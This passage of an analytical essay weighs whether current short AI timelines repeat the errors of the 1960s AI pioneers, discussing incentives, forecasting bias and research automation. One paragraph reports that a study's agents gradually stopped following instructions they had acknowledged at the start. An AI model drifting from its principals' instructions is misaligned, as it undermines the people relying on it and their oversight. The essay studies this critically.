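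McDermott's "wishful mnemonics" have also survived. In September 2026 President Trump proposed at the United Nations that people call the most advanced AI "super intelligence" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and lawmaking. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since the Dartmouth proposal. Giving one name to chess programs, translation and the prediction of protein shapes makes progress in one seem like progress in all. This is a fair criticism of forecasts based on headlines, but much less so of those based on test results, which would be the same whatever people called the models.

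### Incentives and ordinary bias

Far more money is at stake today than ARPA ever spent. In October 2025 investors bought OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation, about 25 times the annualized revenue the company had reached by the end of the year. An investor who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 will pay more for such shares than one who expects it by 2060, so company leaders have a strong reason to give early dates. People who already believe in early dates also have a strong reason to start or join AI companies.

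Recent forecasts fit the idea that incentives shorten timelines. Amodei predicted AI broadly better than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027, while superforecasters gave 2047 for a less demanding milestone. But Amodei also sees models before the public does, and some people with little to gain agree with him more than with the superforecasters. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and has no AI model to sell. His case, like Good's in the 1960s, suggests that people can expect AI soon without having an incentive to do so.

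Companies also say things that do not obviously help them raise money. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, hoped the publication would lead the industry to agree on "common limits". Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and wrote that companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

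The published figures are better evidence of sincerity than the calls for limits. A company that privately expected progress to stop could safely promise to stay within a limit it did not expect to reach, and warnings that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertise its power. Resigning is a greater sacrifice. Sinha mentions an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who left publicly in 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But sincerity only rules out deliberate exaggeration, and a sincere forecast can still be wrong, as Simon's were.

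Competition has made the forecasts harder to check. In 1965 Dreyfus could criticise GPS in detail because Newell and Simon had published what it did step by step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the support for METR's conclusions on trust.

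The planning fallacy presumably still affects people who build AI. In 2025 Altman expected OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, about three years later. If he underestimated the time by the same factor as the thesis students, OpenAI will have one around 2030, or around 2037 if he was as far off as Simon and Newell were about chess.

It is unclear whether anyone should make this correction, though. Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI tests more often than they have overestimated it. Unlike Simon, they learn of their errors quickly, because others score their predictions within a year or two.

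### Whether history is repeating

Those who think today's short timelines repeat the founders' mistake can make a good case while accepting that current models are impressive, because the founders' programs were impressive too. The founders' forecasts failed because the work contained steps they did not know about, and no measurement of the known steps could have revealed them. Trends in loss or in the length of software tasks that models can complete cannot reveal unknown steps either.

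The missing step may be learning from experience over days and weeks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game thirty times and did not improve, even though they took notes on what they had learned. Kirgis and colleagues' own agents gradually stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. If fixing this needs a new idea, predicting when it will come may be as hard as predicting the arrival of machine learning was for Simon.

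Their opponents reply that the comparison fails because today's systems already do much of the work of AI research, whereas in 1960 nobody used the General Problem Solver for anything. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports that by May 2026 most of the people he met at leading AI companies wrote all their code through AI. He also reports that a model had scored 93.9% on a standard test of fixing software faults, about as high as the test's own errors allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model doing part of the work of building another. Rather than extrapolating from handling blocks to reading newspapers, these forecasters expect such systems to do the rest of AI research and to help researchers find whatever is missing.

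This difference is serious enough to make a simple appeal to the 1960s unconvincing. But AI could do most of a job and still be far from doing all of it. Suppose programming takes up 60% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing. The other 40% remains, so research goes at most two and a half times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). For research to go faster than that, AI must also take over choosing questions and judging results, which is where the agents in both studies did worst. The optimists may well be right that this will happen soon, since models have improved at almost everything else, but the evidence is still mainly extrapolation.

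In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject both sides' assumption that the main question is when AI will be capable enough. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its abilities do. Many heads of AI companies, they say, believe instead that superintelligence will simply overcome these obstacles. Their position develops *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

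The slow spread of driverless taxis supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue counts somewhat against it. The two also helped run the study of research agents, so its results are not independent support for their view. Their argument is probably weakest inside the AI companies, which can change how they work much faster than a hospital can. If AI took over research there, its abilities could advance a long way while other organisations were still deciding how to use the previous version.

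If they are right, a forecaster could correctly predict when human-level AI will arrive and still expect its effects on the rest of the economy decades too early.
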